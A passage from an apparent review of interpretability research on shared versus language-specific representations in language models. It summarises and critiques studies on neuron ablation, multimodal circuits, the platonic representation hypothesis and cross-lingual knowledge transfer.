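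Tang and colleagues then set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the results.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
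| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

The neurons matter, since removing random ones instead had almost no effect. But "language-specific" is too strong a term. Removing the Spanish neurons harmed French almost as much as removing the French ones did. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages share.

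The selection rule can label a neuron specific to a language even when several languages share it. For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of both French and Spanish tokens, and on 2% of tokens in the other languages, scores 1.03, still far below the maximum. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) makes the same criticism. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the rule to both neurons and autoencoder features. If the conclusion in its title is right, some of these components respond more to an alphabet than to a language.

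*Neural FOXP2* (2026) objects that the rule finds neurons whose activity correlates with a language, when the more useful question is which changes would make a model use that language by default. Tang and colleagues partly answered this question. When they raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activity on Indonesian text, the share of Indonesian questions that Llama-2 answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%.

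*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studied antonyms in several languages and describes language-specific neurons as spread throughout the model, although many of its clearest examples, such as one for Arabic grammatical forms, are in late layers. The concentration of these neurons at both ends of the model that Tang and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on the models and selection rule they used.

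### Removing a core

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, removed individual parameters from six models of the Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each. They first trained each model further on English, Chinese and French novels separately. A parameter θ was important for a language if it was large and the training loss was sensitive to it:

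importance(θ) = |θ| · Σ_t |∂loss/∂θ| at training step t

They added up each parameter's importance for the three languages and defined the top 1% as the shared core. To find the parameters specific to each language, they ranked all parameters by importance in each of the three and chose the 1% whose rank in that language most exceeded the higher of their ranks in the other two.

Setting the core to zero destroyed the models' language ability. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, and classifiers for properties such as sentence structure did worse in English, French and Chinese. Removing a language-specific set had milder, more selective effects.

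Cui and colleagues mainly aimed to predict brain activity. They used the models' last-layer hidden states to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60%, while removing random parameters reduced it much less. Removing the language-specific sets had a smaller effect than removing the core, and mostly for native speakers of the matching language, although removing either the English or the French set affected predictions for both English and French speakers.

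Cui and colleagues describe a shared backbone with embedded specialisations, but the difference in damage between the core and the language-specific sets is partly due to how the parameters were selected. A parameter at the 60th percentile of importance for French and the 10th for English and Chinese has a specificity score of 0.5, while one at the 99.9th percentile for all three scores zero. The language-specific sets can therefore contain many parameters of modest importance, while the core by definition contains the most important ones.

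The core also need not be where the model represents meanings. A parameter may be essential in every language because it keeps the hidden states in a workable range, just as every program on a computer needs the power supply, whether or not the programs share code. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the core also made the hidden states of the three languages overlap, so the core evidently helps to keep languages apart as well. The study can't show which layers or components matter most, because Cui and colleagues took 1% of the parameters from each type of component in every layer. They acknowledge that general damage to the model may partly explain why it predicted brain activity less well, and suggest comparing lesions that harm language modelling equally.

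### Clusters of English and Mandarin

Sparse autoencoders assume that concepts are straight directions. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, drop this assumption and treat a concept as a dense cluster of hidden states, whatever its shape. They collected hidden states from English and Mandarin text, found clusters separately at each layer, and let each token belong to several clusters to different degrees. To test sharing, they took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences and calculated how each sentence's tokens were distributed over the clusters. The shared mass of a pair is:

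shared mass = Σ_c min(p_English(c), p_Mandarin(c))

If the English sentence is split equally between clusters A and B, and the Mandarin sentence between A and C, the shared mass is 0.5. Specht and colleagues compared the shared mass with its average for randomly paired sentences.

| Model | Translations | Random pairs | Difference | Layer of largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 5 of 12 |
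| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 2 of 32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 7 of 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 8 of 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 10 of 64 |

The first three numerical columns are averages over all layers, and layers are numbered from 0. GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, shows almost no sharing. Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing between distant languages depends on training and is not universal. Within the Qwen family, sharing did not increase with model size, unlike the overlap in Claude.

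In Llama and all three Qwen models, the largest difference was in the first quarter of the network, which is a problem for the hypothesis because it places the hub in the middle layers. But the measure detects sharing only when whole hidden states from both languages fall into the same cluster. In the toy example, clustering would probably separate English from Chinese, giving a shared mass of zero, although an autoencoder would find the same "dog" feature in both languages. Low values in the middle layers therefore don't rule out shared features within the hidden states.

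The method also assigns fewer tokens to clusters in deeper layers, about 40% compared with 65% in the early layers, which leaves less to share. The early peaks may not reflect meaning either. Translations tend to match in punctuation, such as question marks, more often than random pairs, and much of the difference between translations and random pairs came from clusters that Specht and colleagues had not labelled as semantic or syntactic.

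### A hub, scattered features or a core with attachments

The circuits found so far look more like collections of separate shared features than like one central hub in the strict sense, in which all tasks would depend on the same components in the same layers. In the antonym circuit, features for smallness, opposites and largeness do different jobs at different depths. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the multilingual features for different grammatical properties, such as masculine gender and past tense, overlapped by only 14% on average.

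Most studies, however, place the language-specific parts towards the ends of the network, and Lindsey and colleagues and Harrasse and colleagues both found that sharing is greatest in the middle. This is closer to a shared core with attachments that convert each language into shared features and back. An example from Tang and colleagues shows how an attachment might fail. When they set the neurons for Simplified Chinese to zero and asked Llama-2 a question in that language about climbing Everest, it answered in a jumble of Traditional Chinese and English but still described a climber at the summit.

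The core most plausibly consists of many separate features, with information about the language carried alongside them. A more systematic removal experiment could test this. Researchers would remove the middle-layer features that one task depends on, such as finding antonyms, and then test that task and others in several languages. As a control, they would remove other features whose loss harms ordinary text prediction equally. If the model failed at antonyms in every language but could still do arithmetic and recall facts, the core would be a collection of separate shared features. If it failed at all tasks that depend on meaning but still wrote grammatical sentences in the right language, that would be strong evidence for a single hub.

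To test the language-specific parts, researchers need to ask the model questions in one language and have it answer in another. Removing the parts that write French should impair its French answers to English questions but not its English answers to French questions, and removing the parts that read French should do the reverse. If either removal impaired both, the French-specific parts would be helping to process meaning, and the model would be less centralised than the hypothesis claims.

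## The same task given as text, image or sound

A photograph and its caption share no words or characters, so comparing them is a harder test of a shared space than comparing two translations. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

### How images and sound become tokens

A typical vision-language model cuts an image into small square patches. A separate network, the image encoder, turns the patches into vectors, and an adapter converts these to the format of the language model's token vectors. The language model receives them in one sequence with the words of the prompt. Each image vector has a position in that sequence and a hidden state at every layer, as a word does. An audio encoder can supply sound in much the same way.

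LLaVA (2023) adds an image encoder to a text model that was already trained. Its training had to fit the image vectors to layers that already processed text, so some similarity between images and text is almost built in. LLaVA's encoder also comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Meta trained Chameleon (2024) on text and images together from the start. That training didn't require the two to share a space, so a hub in Chameleon would be better evidence that models develop one on their own. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) is an intermediate case. It has an image encoder and an adapter, but its language model learned from images throughout its training.

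### Captions, colours and animal sounds

Wu and colleagues compared the hidden states for 1,000 photographs and their captions in the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and Chameleon. In both models, the hidden states for images were more similar to those for their own captions than to those for other captions. As with the translations, though, a model could produce this result by representing only the general topic.

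The logit lens can also be applied to a single image patch. In both LLaVA and Chameleon, nouns from an image's caption were more probable at its patches than nouns from an unrelated caption. A stricter test used the label of the object that filled most of a patch. In LLaVA, the correct label was much more probable than a random one. In Chameleon, where evidence would be more informative, the correct label was more probable at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

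Wu and colleagues also showed LLaVA images that were entirely red, green, blue or black. At the best layer, the token closest to a patch's hidden state was the name of its colour for a little over 20% of patches, which is far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. But the prompt asked about the colour before the image, so the question may have pushed the hidden states towards colour words.

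To test whether Chameleon uses such a representation, Wu and colleagues gave it images that contained two colours. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the hidden states at the patches of one colour with the output embedding of a new colour word minus that of the old one. They then asked the model which two colours were in the image. The unedited colour was a control, because an edit that simply made the model more likely to name the new colour should have disturbed both halves of the answer. An edit therefore counted as a success only if the model named both the new colour and the unedited one. At the best layer, over 80% of 48 edits succeeded.

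The control shows that the effect was tied to particular patches. It doesn't show that Chameleon normally represents green patches this way, since the edit is close to writing the word "green" into part of the image. Wu and colleagues dispute that comparison, partly because Chameleon wasn't trained on half-images. Still, a model that can use a word's vector at an image position may ordinarily store something different there. That would explain the weak result with object labels.

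The experiment with sound avoids this problem, because the answer was not the inserted word. Wu and colleagues gave SALMONN, a model that accepts audio, 1,000 animal sounds, each with the question "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, they added the output embedding of a different animal's name and subtracted that of the real animal's name. Replacing a mammal with a non-mammal made "Yes" less probable, and the reverse edit made it more probable. A general disturbance would be unlikely to shift the answer in the right direction both times. The model evidently applied information about the named animal to a state that came from a sound. Without any edits, SALMONN's hidden states for 1,000 sound clips were also more similar to the right labels, such as "duck quacking", than to other labels.

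### Different circuits for one task

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared the circuits that three vision-language models (Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B) use for text and for images. Each of five tasks had a text version and an image version. In the counting task, for example, the input was either the words "book tree book cup cup ball tree" or a picture of such objects, and the model had to count the trees. The other tasks were to solve a sum, name the colour of an object from its place in a row, recall a fact about a person or landmark, and classify a scene as happy, sad or neutral.

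To find a circuit, they paired each prompt with another that had a different answer. They then estimated how much each attention head or neuron would affect the answer if it took its activity from the second prompt:

effect ≈ |(a′ − a) · g|

Here a is the component's activity on the original prompt and a′ its activity on the other one. The gradient g measures how strongly a small change in that activity shifts the model's preference between the two answers. Nikankin and colleagues ranked the components by this effect and kept as few as they could while preserving over 80% of the model's performance. They measured performance by faithfulness:

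F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D is the correct answer's score before the softmax minus the score of the other prompt's answer. D_full is this difference in the normal model, D_circuit is the difference when only the circuit keeps its normal activity, and D_none is the difference when no component does. If these are 5, 3 and −5, the faithfulness is 8/10, or 80%. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which occupy more positions.

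Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit into the components that worked at the data (the image or its text equivalent), at the question, and at the last position, where the model produces the answer. For each part, they measured overlap as the share of components in either circuit that were in both, as Lindsey and colleagues did for features, and corrected for the overlap of random circuits. They also swapped each part between the text and image circuits to test whether the circuits stayed faithful.

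| Part of the circuit | Overlap between text and image | Faithfulness after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | about 0% | falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | stays high |
| Last position | 38% | stays high |

The average overlap was 18%, but this measure makes sharing look rather small. Without the correction for chance, two circuits of 100 components that share 55 score 55/145, or 38%. A circuit of 50 components that lies entirely inside one of 100 scores only 50%.

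The swaps are better evidence about whether there is a hub than the overlap is. At the question and the last position, either set of components could replace the other, which would be hard to explain if they read and wrote incompatible representations. But the question was worded almost identically in both versions, so some interchangeability there is unsurprising. At the data positions, the text components could not replace the image components at all. Gemma 3 showed the same pattern as the other models, so learning from images throughout training did not produce a single circuit for text and images.

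### A text-like form that arrives too late

If a model processes images and text in a shared space, an image's hidden states should come to resemble those of equivalent text. For each image position, Nikankin and colleagues found the most similar position in the matching text at the same layer, then averaged these similarities. The average rose gradually with depth, although in Gemma it was high through most of the model. The measure doesn't subtract the similarity of mismatched pairs, so part of the rise could come from all hidden states becoming more similar, even those of unrelated inputs.

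In many cases, the similarity became high only after attention had moved much of the image's information to later positions, so the text-like representation came too late to influence the answer much. To make it available sooner, the researchers used back-patching. They ran the model once, saved the hidden states at the image positions in a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. For counting in Gemma, the best version copied states from around layer 36 to around layer 5.

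Back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gains varied greatly, as these three tasks show.

| Task | Model | Text accuracy | Image accuracy | Gain on images, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour by position | Qwen2-VL | 86.8% | 74.2% | 0.6 |
| Colour by position | Pixtral | 77.4% | 80.6% | 4.0 |
| Colour by position | Gemma 3 | 76.1% | 46.0% | 1.5 |
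| Factual recall | Qwen2-VL | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 |
| Factual recall | Pixtral | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 |
| Factual recall | Gemma 3 | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2-VL | 97.4% | 92.6% | 2.1 |
| Sentiment | Pixtral | 98.3% | 69.7% | 17.8 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 | 98.7% | 92.6% | 5.5 |

Late alignment seems to explain much of Pixtral's difficulty with sentiment in images, but little of its difficulty with facts about people and landmarks. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that recognising a person or landmark may need more processing at the question positions.

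The extra pass also gives the model more computation, which might raise accuracy regardless of what the states contain. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the text prompts, and the gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. But text had less room to improve. Qwen2-VL, for example, already solved 99.2% of the typed sums. Better evidence against the extra-computation explanation is that repeating the procedure usually lowered accuracy, though the researchers attribute this to the states becoming increasingly unfamiliar to the model. The reported gains are also somewhat inflated because they are the best from a search over many pairs of layers. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, back-patching raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

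If alignment comes late, the semantic hub hypothesis could be right about similarity at the image positions but largely wrong about use. An image can pass the similarity test in the later layers while the model answers mostly from information it collected earlier, in a less text-like form. The model might still have a hub at other positions. When it moves information from the image to the question's words, it may put that information in the same form as information from text, which would fit the successful swaps. A direct test would be to copy the hidden states at the question from a text prompt with three trees into a prompt with a picture of two. If the model then answered "three", that would show it can use the text-derived states in place of the image-derived ones.

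### Questions that change the image

An image placed before the question has the same hidden states whatever the question is, because attention draws only on earlier positions. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question before the image and studied how it changed the image's hidden states in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B.

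The researchers used images of simple coloured shapes with questions such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" A classifier could tell from an object's hidden states whether the question was about that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones. When the researchers replaced the question with a plain description of the image, or removed the text entirely, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. The hidden states therefore marked the object relevant to the question, not just any object the text mentioned.

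Song and colleagues then averaged the difference between an object's states when it was relevant and when it was not. Adding this vector to a blue cross's states could make the model include the cross in a count of green shapes. In Qwen2.5-VL, such edits changed about 60% of the counts and nearly all the answers to yes/no and spatial questions. Vectors from one task usually worked on the others, although the one from spatial questions transferred poorly to counting. They also worked on photographs, despite coming from drawings of shapes. Random vectors did consistently worse.

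The question also strengthened the directions for particular properties of an object, mainly shape when the model was asked to focus on shape and mainly colour when it was asked about colour. When a question identified an object by its location, the model strengthened that object's colour and shape in the late layers, several layers after it had marked the object as relevant. To test whether this late strengthening affected the answer, Song and colleagues froze the object's hidden states from a given layer onwards. This reduced the correct colour's lead over the other object's colour, even when the freeze began in the final layers.

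Late processing at the image positions can therefore affect the answer, so the conclusion from back-patching does not hold for every model and prompt. But the freezing test measured confidence, and a model can still answer correctly with a smaller lead. The study also took its vectors only from image positions. It shows that language and vision interact closely inside the model, but not that an object in a text and one in a picture receive the same mark. To test that, one could take a vector from a written list of objects and add it to an image.

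### Do separately trained models converge?

To test the platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. A vision model found each image's 10 nearest neighbours among the other images, and a language model did the same for the captions. With k = 10, the score for item i is:

s_i = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

If three of the ten neighbours match, the item scores 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that the average score was higher for more capable language models.

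Several papers from 2026 question how much this measure shows. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Two models can then agree because there is nothing closer to choose. When the collection was increased to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, which is below one in a million, but pairs of models of the same kind (two language models or two vision models) kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in large collections. In a large collection, a vision model might match a picture of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the picture's caption to one about the same make of car, so the models disagree even though both choices are reasonable.

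Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew along with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but adding detail beyond about 100 to 250 words barely helped. Smaller experiments with video and audio showed the same loss of agreement in larger collections.

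Searching for the best layers can also inflate the scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, note that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models offer more pairs, so their highest score tends to be larger even if the models are unrelated. Longer vectors also inflate measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and repeated the full search each time. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement then disappeared, but the agreement between nearest neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that looking at the ten nearest neighbours out of about a thousand is not a very local comparison, so this agreement may also reflect broad categories.

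Despite these criticisms, more capable language models do seem to agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that this link levels off for recent models on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but they used the original Wikipedia captions, many of which are short and describe little of the image. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated the comparison with detailed, human-written captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clear visual content seems to matter more than length. They found no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

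Factors other than size can also increase agreement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.184 for a text encoder with 109 million parameters, compared with 0.154 for the best language model tested, which has 72 billion. The encoder learned from texts that accompany images on the web, which may explain much of its advantage.

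Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether one model's vectors can control another. They fitted a rotation between the J-lens word vectors of the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B and those of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B. They rotated Llama's vector for "elephant" minus "dog", which they had left out of the fit, and added it to Qwen3-VL's activations for a photo of a dog. Qwen3-VL's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". A similar method worked between language models and image classifiers trained without text. This is stronger evidence than matching neighbours, because the vectors affect the output. But the classifiers learned categories that people had chosen and named, so language may still have shaped what they learned.

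None of this shows whether a single model has a hub, where images and text would share directions without a rotation. Murphy and Brostow also edited Qwen3-VL in its image encoder, before the image reached the language model's layers. But convergence could make a hub easier to learn. If an image encoder already arranges concepts much as a language model does, a simple adapter may be enough to connect them. Koepke and colleagues cite earlier work in which a linear map connected an image encoder to a language model.

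Poor agreement between separate models isn't evidence against a hub either, because the neighbour score doesn't track whether two kinds of input share a space. CLIP is trained to place matching images and captions close together in one space. Yet on two sets of captioned photographs, Herbst and colleagues found that its image and text neighbours agreed less than those of separately trained vision and language models.

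## How sharing arises in training and whether knowledge carries across languages

There are two reasons to expect a language model to develop a shared representation for different languages, even though training it to predict the next word doesn't directly reward this. A model has a limited number of parameters, so it saves room by learning a fact or rule once and using it in every language. Languages also describe the same world, so their texts contain many of the same patterns. For example, the words for rain and umbrella often appear together in both English and Chinese.

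English and Arabic share almost no tokens, so a model needs some other clue that two words mean the same thing. Translated sentences would help, but the training text may contain few of them. A large model may also have enough room to learn the same thing separately in each language.

### Shared concepts during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) studied when shared concepts appear in EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mainly European languages. They tested 26 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) with concept patching, Dumas and colleagues' method of inserting a concept from one translation into another. They illustrate the method with the model translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. A patch for the concept "mill", averaged over other language pairs, makes the model write "moulin", the French for "mill", instead.

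In their main experiment, Körner and colleagues took the averaged states only from prompts without English or either language of the translation being patched. This largely avoids the problem in the translation experiment by Dumas and colleagues, where one prompt revealed the answer. Körner and colleagues used 256 pairs of nouns and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right.

For most language pairs, even at early checkpoints, the patched model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as it normally translated it, so shared concepts appear early. If the model had learned concepts in English before generalising them, states from an English copying task should have worked much better at first. They had a small early lead when the output was English, but usually none when it was Chinese or Russian. A brief language-specific phase could still have come before the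 first checkpoint. Training used 4 trillion tokens, so evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 150 billion tokens apart.

Patching helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian. This order matches their shares of the training text, which were 50% for English in the first phase, 3–4% for Chinese and 2–3% for Russian. The input language mattered much less than in normal translation, because the patch replaces the states the model computed from the input word.

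In the last tenth of training, the developers added parallel text that matched sentences across several languages, not just with English. Translation improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues credit this text, but the share of high-quality text rose from 9% to 34% at the same time, which could also explain the improvement.

Checking by hand, they also found that some apparent gains from patching had other causes. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", but patching changed the answer to the expected "attorney". Other languages have separate words for the two meanings, so an average over languages keeps only one of them. Similarly, the model copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, but wrote "tower" after patching. These changes raise the score without showing that the model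 translates better. They may explain part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found from averaging. But the automatic score missed some shared meaning, since near misses such as "dress" for "skirt" were more common among the wrong answers than unrelated words.

### Invented languages for a board game

Natural languages differ in vocabulary, grammar and subject matter at once, so it is hard to tell which difference prevents sharing. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) controlled these differences by inventing languages for the board game Othello, in which players place black and white pieces on a 64-square board. Each language had its own tokens for the moves. The researchers wrote each of 20 million games in one randomly chosen language and trained small transformers to predict a legal next move in that language.

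The board position is the meaning that all the languages share. To test whether the model represented it in the same way across languages, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the board position from the hidden states of one language and tested it on another. They also varied the number of anchor tokens, which stand for the same move in both languages and are unrelated to anchoring to a dominant language. The table shows the share of squares that the classifier predicted correctly when the first language used one token per move.

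| Second language | No anchor tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per move | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One to three tokens per move | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Separate tokens for row and column | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Four anchor tokens were enough to align the representations almost completely. Without anchor tokens, models trained on 20 or 100 languages aligned languages within clusters but not across them. Languages can therefore come to share representations without having tokens in common, but not reliably.

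Hua and colleagues next tested whether learning in one language would help in another. They first trained models only on games with the same three opening moves, which left room for improvement, then trained them on more varied games in one language. Even with eight anchor tokens and well-aligned representations, performance in the other language fell.

The models did use the shared board representation. When Hua and colleagues edited the board inside an aligned model, a classifier trained on the other language guided the edit almost as well as one trained on the same language (average errors of 0.20 and 0.19 in the predicted moves, compared with 2.68 for no edit). One possible explanation is that the extra training mainly changed how the model turned a board position into the tokens of one language. This would fit their finding that, when models read two languages but always wrote their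 predictions in a common third one, extra training in either input language improved performance in both.

### Learning a fact once or twice

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, studied facts instead of game moves. They trained models with about 2 million parameters on invented facts about people's births and deaths, written in two artificial languages. The models recalled over 99% of facts in the language in which they had learned them, but between 40% and 100% in the other language. To explain the difference, Blum and colleagues defined a language unification score:

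unification = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X and Y are the sets of hidden states for one fact in the two languages, and sim is the average cosine similarity. The score correlated at 0.97 with recall in the other language. Adding facts written in both languages raised recall too, so the correlation doesn't prove that unified representations caused the transfer. Models that transferred poorly went through an early phase in which sentences grouped by language more than by meaning.

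Blum and colleagues argue that this happens when the language is easy to identify and helps to predict the answer. For example, Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model can improve its guesses by recognising Spanish before it has learned any particular fact. To test this, they added the same new facts in two ways, either making each answer equally common in both languages or exaggerating the existing differences. Transfer was worst with the exaggerated differences.

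These results don't contradict those of Hua and colleagues, although transfer followed alignment in one study and not in the other. The names, cities and years were the same tokens in both artificial languages, so the languages already had a common output.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and Arabic. They added 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared a known number of times in each language, from 0 to 1,000. They then estimated how much each appearance improved the answers to Arabic questions:

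accuracy in Arabic = a + b_Arabic · N_Arabic + b_English · N_English

sharing from English to Arabic = 100% × b_English / b_Arabic

N is the number of times a fact appears in each language. If an Arabic appearance raised accuracy in Arabic by 0.05 percentage points and an English one raised it by 0.01, sharing would be 20%. The average over both directions was only 0.9% in the small model and 5.9% in the large one. A small English–Russian model reached 1.9%. Spare capacity can't fully explain the low sharing, because the large model had more room to learn facts twice but shared slightly more.

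To isolate the effect of tokens, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two otherwise identical copies of English, each with its own set of tokens. Sharing was effectively zero, at −2.6% in the small model and −1.5% in the large one. The embeddings of the two copies had a similar structure, and a linear transformation could largely align them, but the two versions of a word did not have similar embeddings. Two languages can therefore have similar geometry in one model without sharing a space.

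The researchers could restore sharing by tying part of each pair of embeddings, so that the model learned that part together. Tying a fifth of each embedding gave 8.6% sharing, while tying half gave 82.7%. For English and Arabic, they replaced each Arabic word with an English translation but kept the Arabic word order, which raised sharing in the small model from 0.9% to 12.6%. Shuffling the dictionary reduced it to 3.0%, so the tokens had to match in meaning as well as in form. Since 12.6% is still low, separate tokens explain only part of the lack of sharing.

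These models had fewer chances to connect languages than many others, because Gaber and colleagues made sure that no document appeared in both English and Arabic. EuroLLM, by contrast, was trained on parallel text throughout. Common nouns like "mill" also appear far more often than the name of an invented company. A model might share its representations of "company" and "bicycle" across languages but fail to link a name in Arabic letters to Cultramive.

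### Asking for facts in another language

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested finished models on facts that are probably well known in only one language. They chose topics with an article in just one of 12 Wikipedias, such as Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 questions about these topics, with human checks, and translated each into the other 11 languages. The transfer score is the share of the questions a model answers correctly in the original language that it also answers correctly in another language.

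| Model | Right in both languages | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

In the Qwen 2.5 family, transfer between languages rose quickly with model size up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase added only about 7 percentage points. The writing system also mattered. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it knew from German to Indonesian, an unrelated language with the same alphabet, but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese.

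A missing Wikipedia article doesn't guarantee that a model never saw the fact in that language, so some successes may come from learning it separately in each language. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that even knowledge that is consistent across languages is often stored separately for each one.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, addressed this problem by controlling the training text. They further trained a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. Each question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were chosen to be plausible. The table shows the model's accuracy in Persian on facts that it got right in English.

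| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| All mentions of the subjects removed | 39.9% |
| Complete | 59.7% |
| Similar amount of unrelated text removed | 61.6% |

With the subjects removed, the model got 24.4% of the Persian questions right even when it had failed in English. If we treat this as the rate of lucky guesses, the share of facts that transferred is (39.9 − 24.4) / (100 − 24.4), or about a fifth. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the model must also have guessed some of the English answers correctly.

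Facts whose subjects appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text hardly transferred. For subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, accuracy was 46% to 51%. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that recall in OLMo-7B depended mainly on how often a fact appeared, though some rare facts in other languages carried over from English, especially those involving names.

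### Where the answer gets lost

A model that answers a factual question correctly in one language can get it wrong in another for three reasons. It may not map the question to the shared representation, for example because it doesn't link a name in another script to the same entity. It may map the question correctly but fail to retrieve the fact. Or it may retrieve the fact but fail to express it in the right language.

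Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints. Its transfer score was 62.3% with no hint, 70.0% when they named the original language, and 75.8% when they also gave the article's title in that language. The score rose to 96.0% when they supplied the relevant passage in the original language. The model could therefore usually interpret the question and write the answer, and its main difficulty was retrieving the fact from memory.

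Unrecognised names explain part of this difficulty. After correcting for question difficulty and the models' general ability in each language, *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found no significant gap between languages with the same script, but 13% lower accuracy between languages with different scripts. Training a model to consider different spellings of a name reduced the gap. But simply seeing a name in the new script doesn't seem to be enough. When Oji and colleagues put the removed names back in neutral Persian sentences, accuracy on the facts known in English fell from 39.9% to 35.6%.

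Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that models can often recall a fact learned in one language when asked in another, but with less confidence. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash what year the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, and its answers in other languages were spread around the correct year, 1992. If the fact were completely inaccessible in those languages, the wrong answers should have been unrelated to the correct one.

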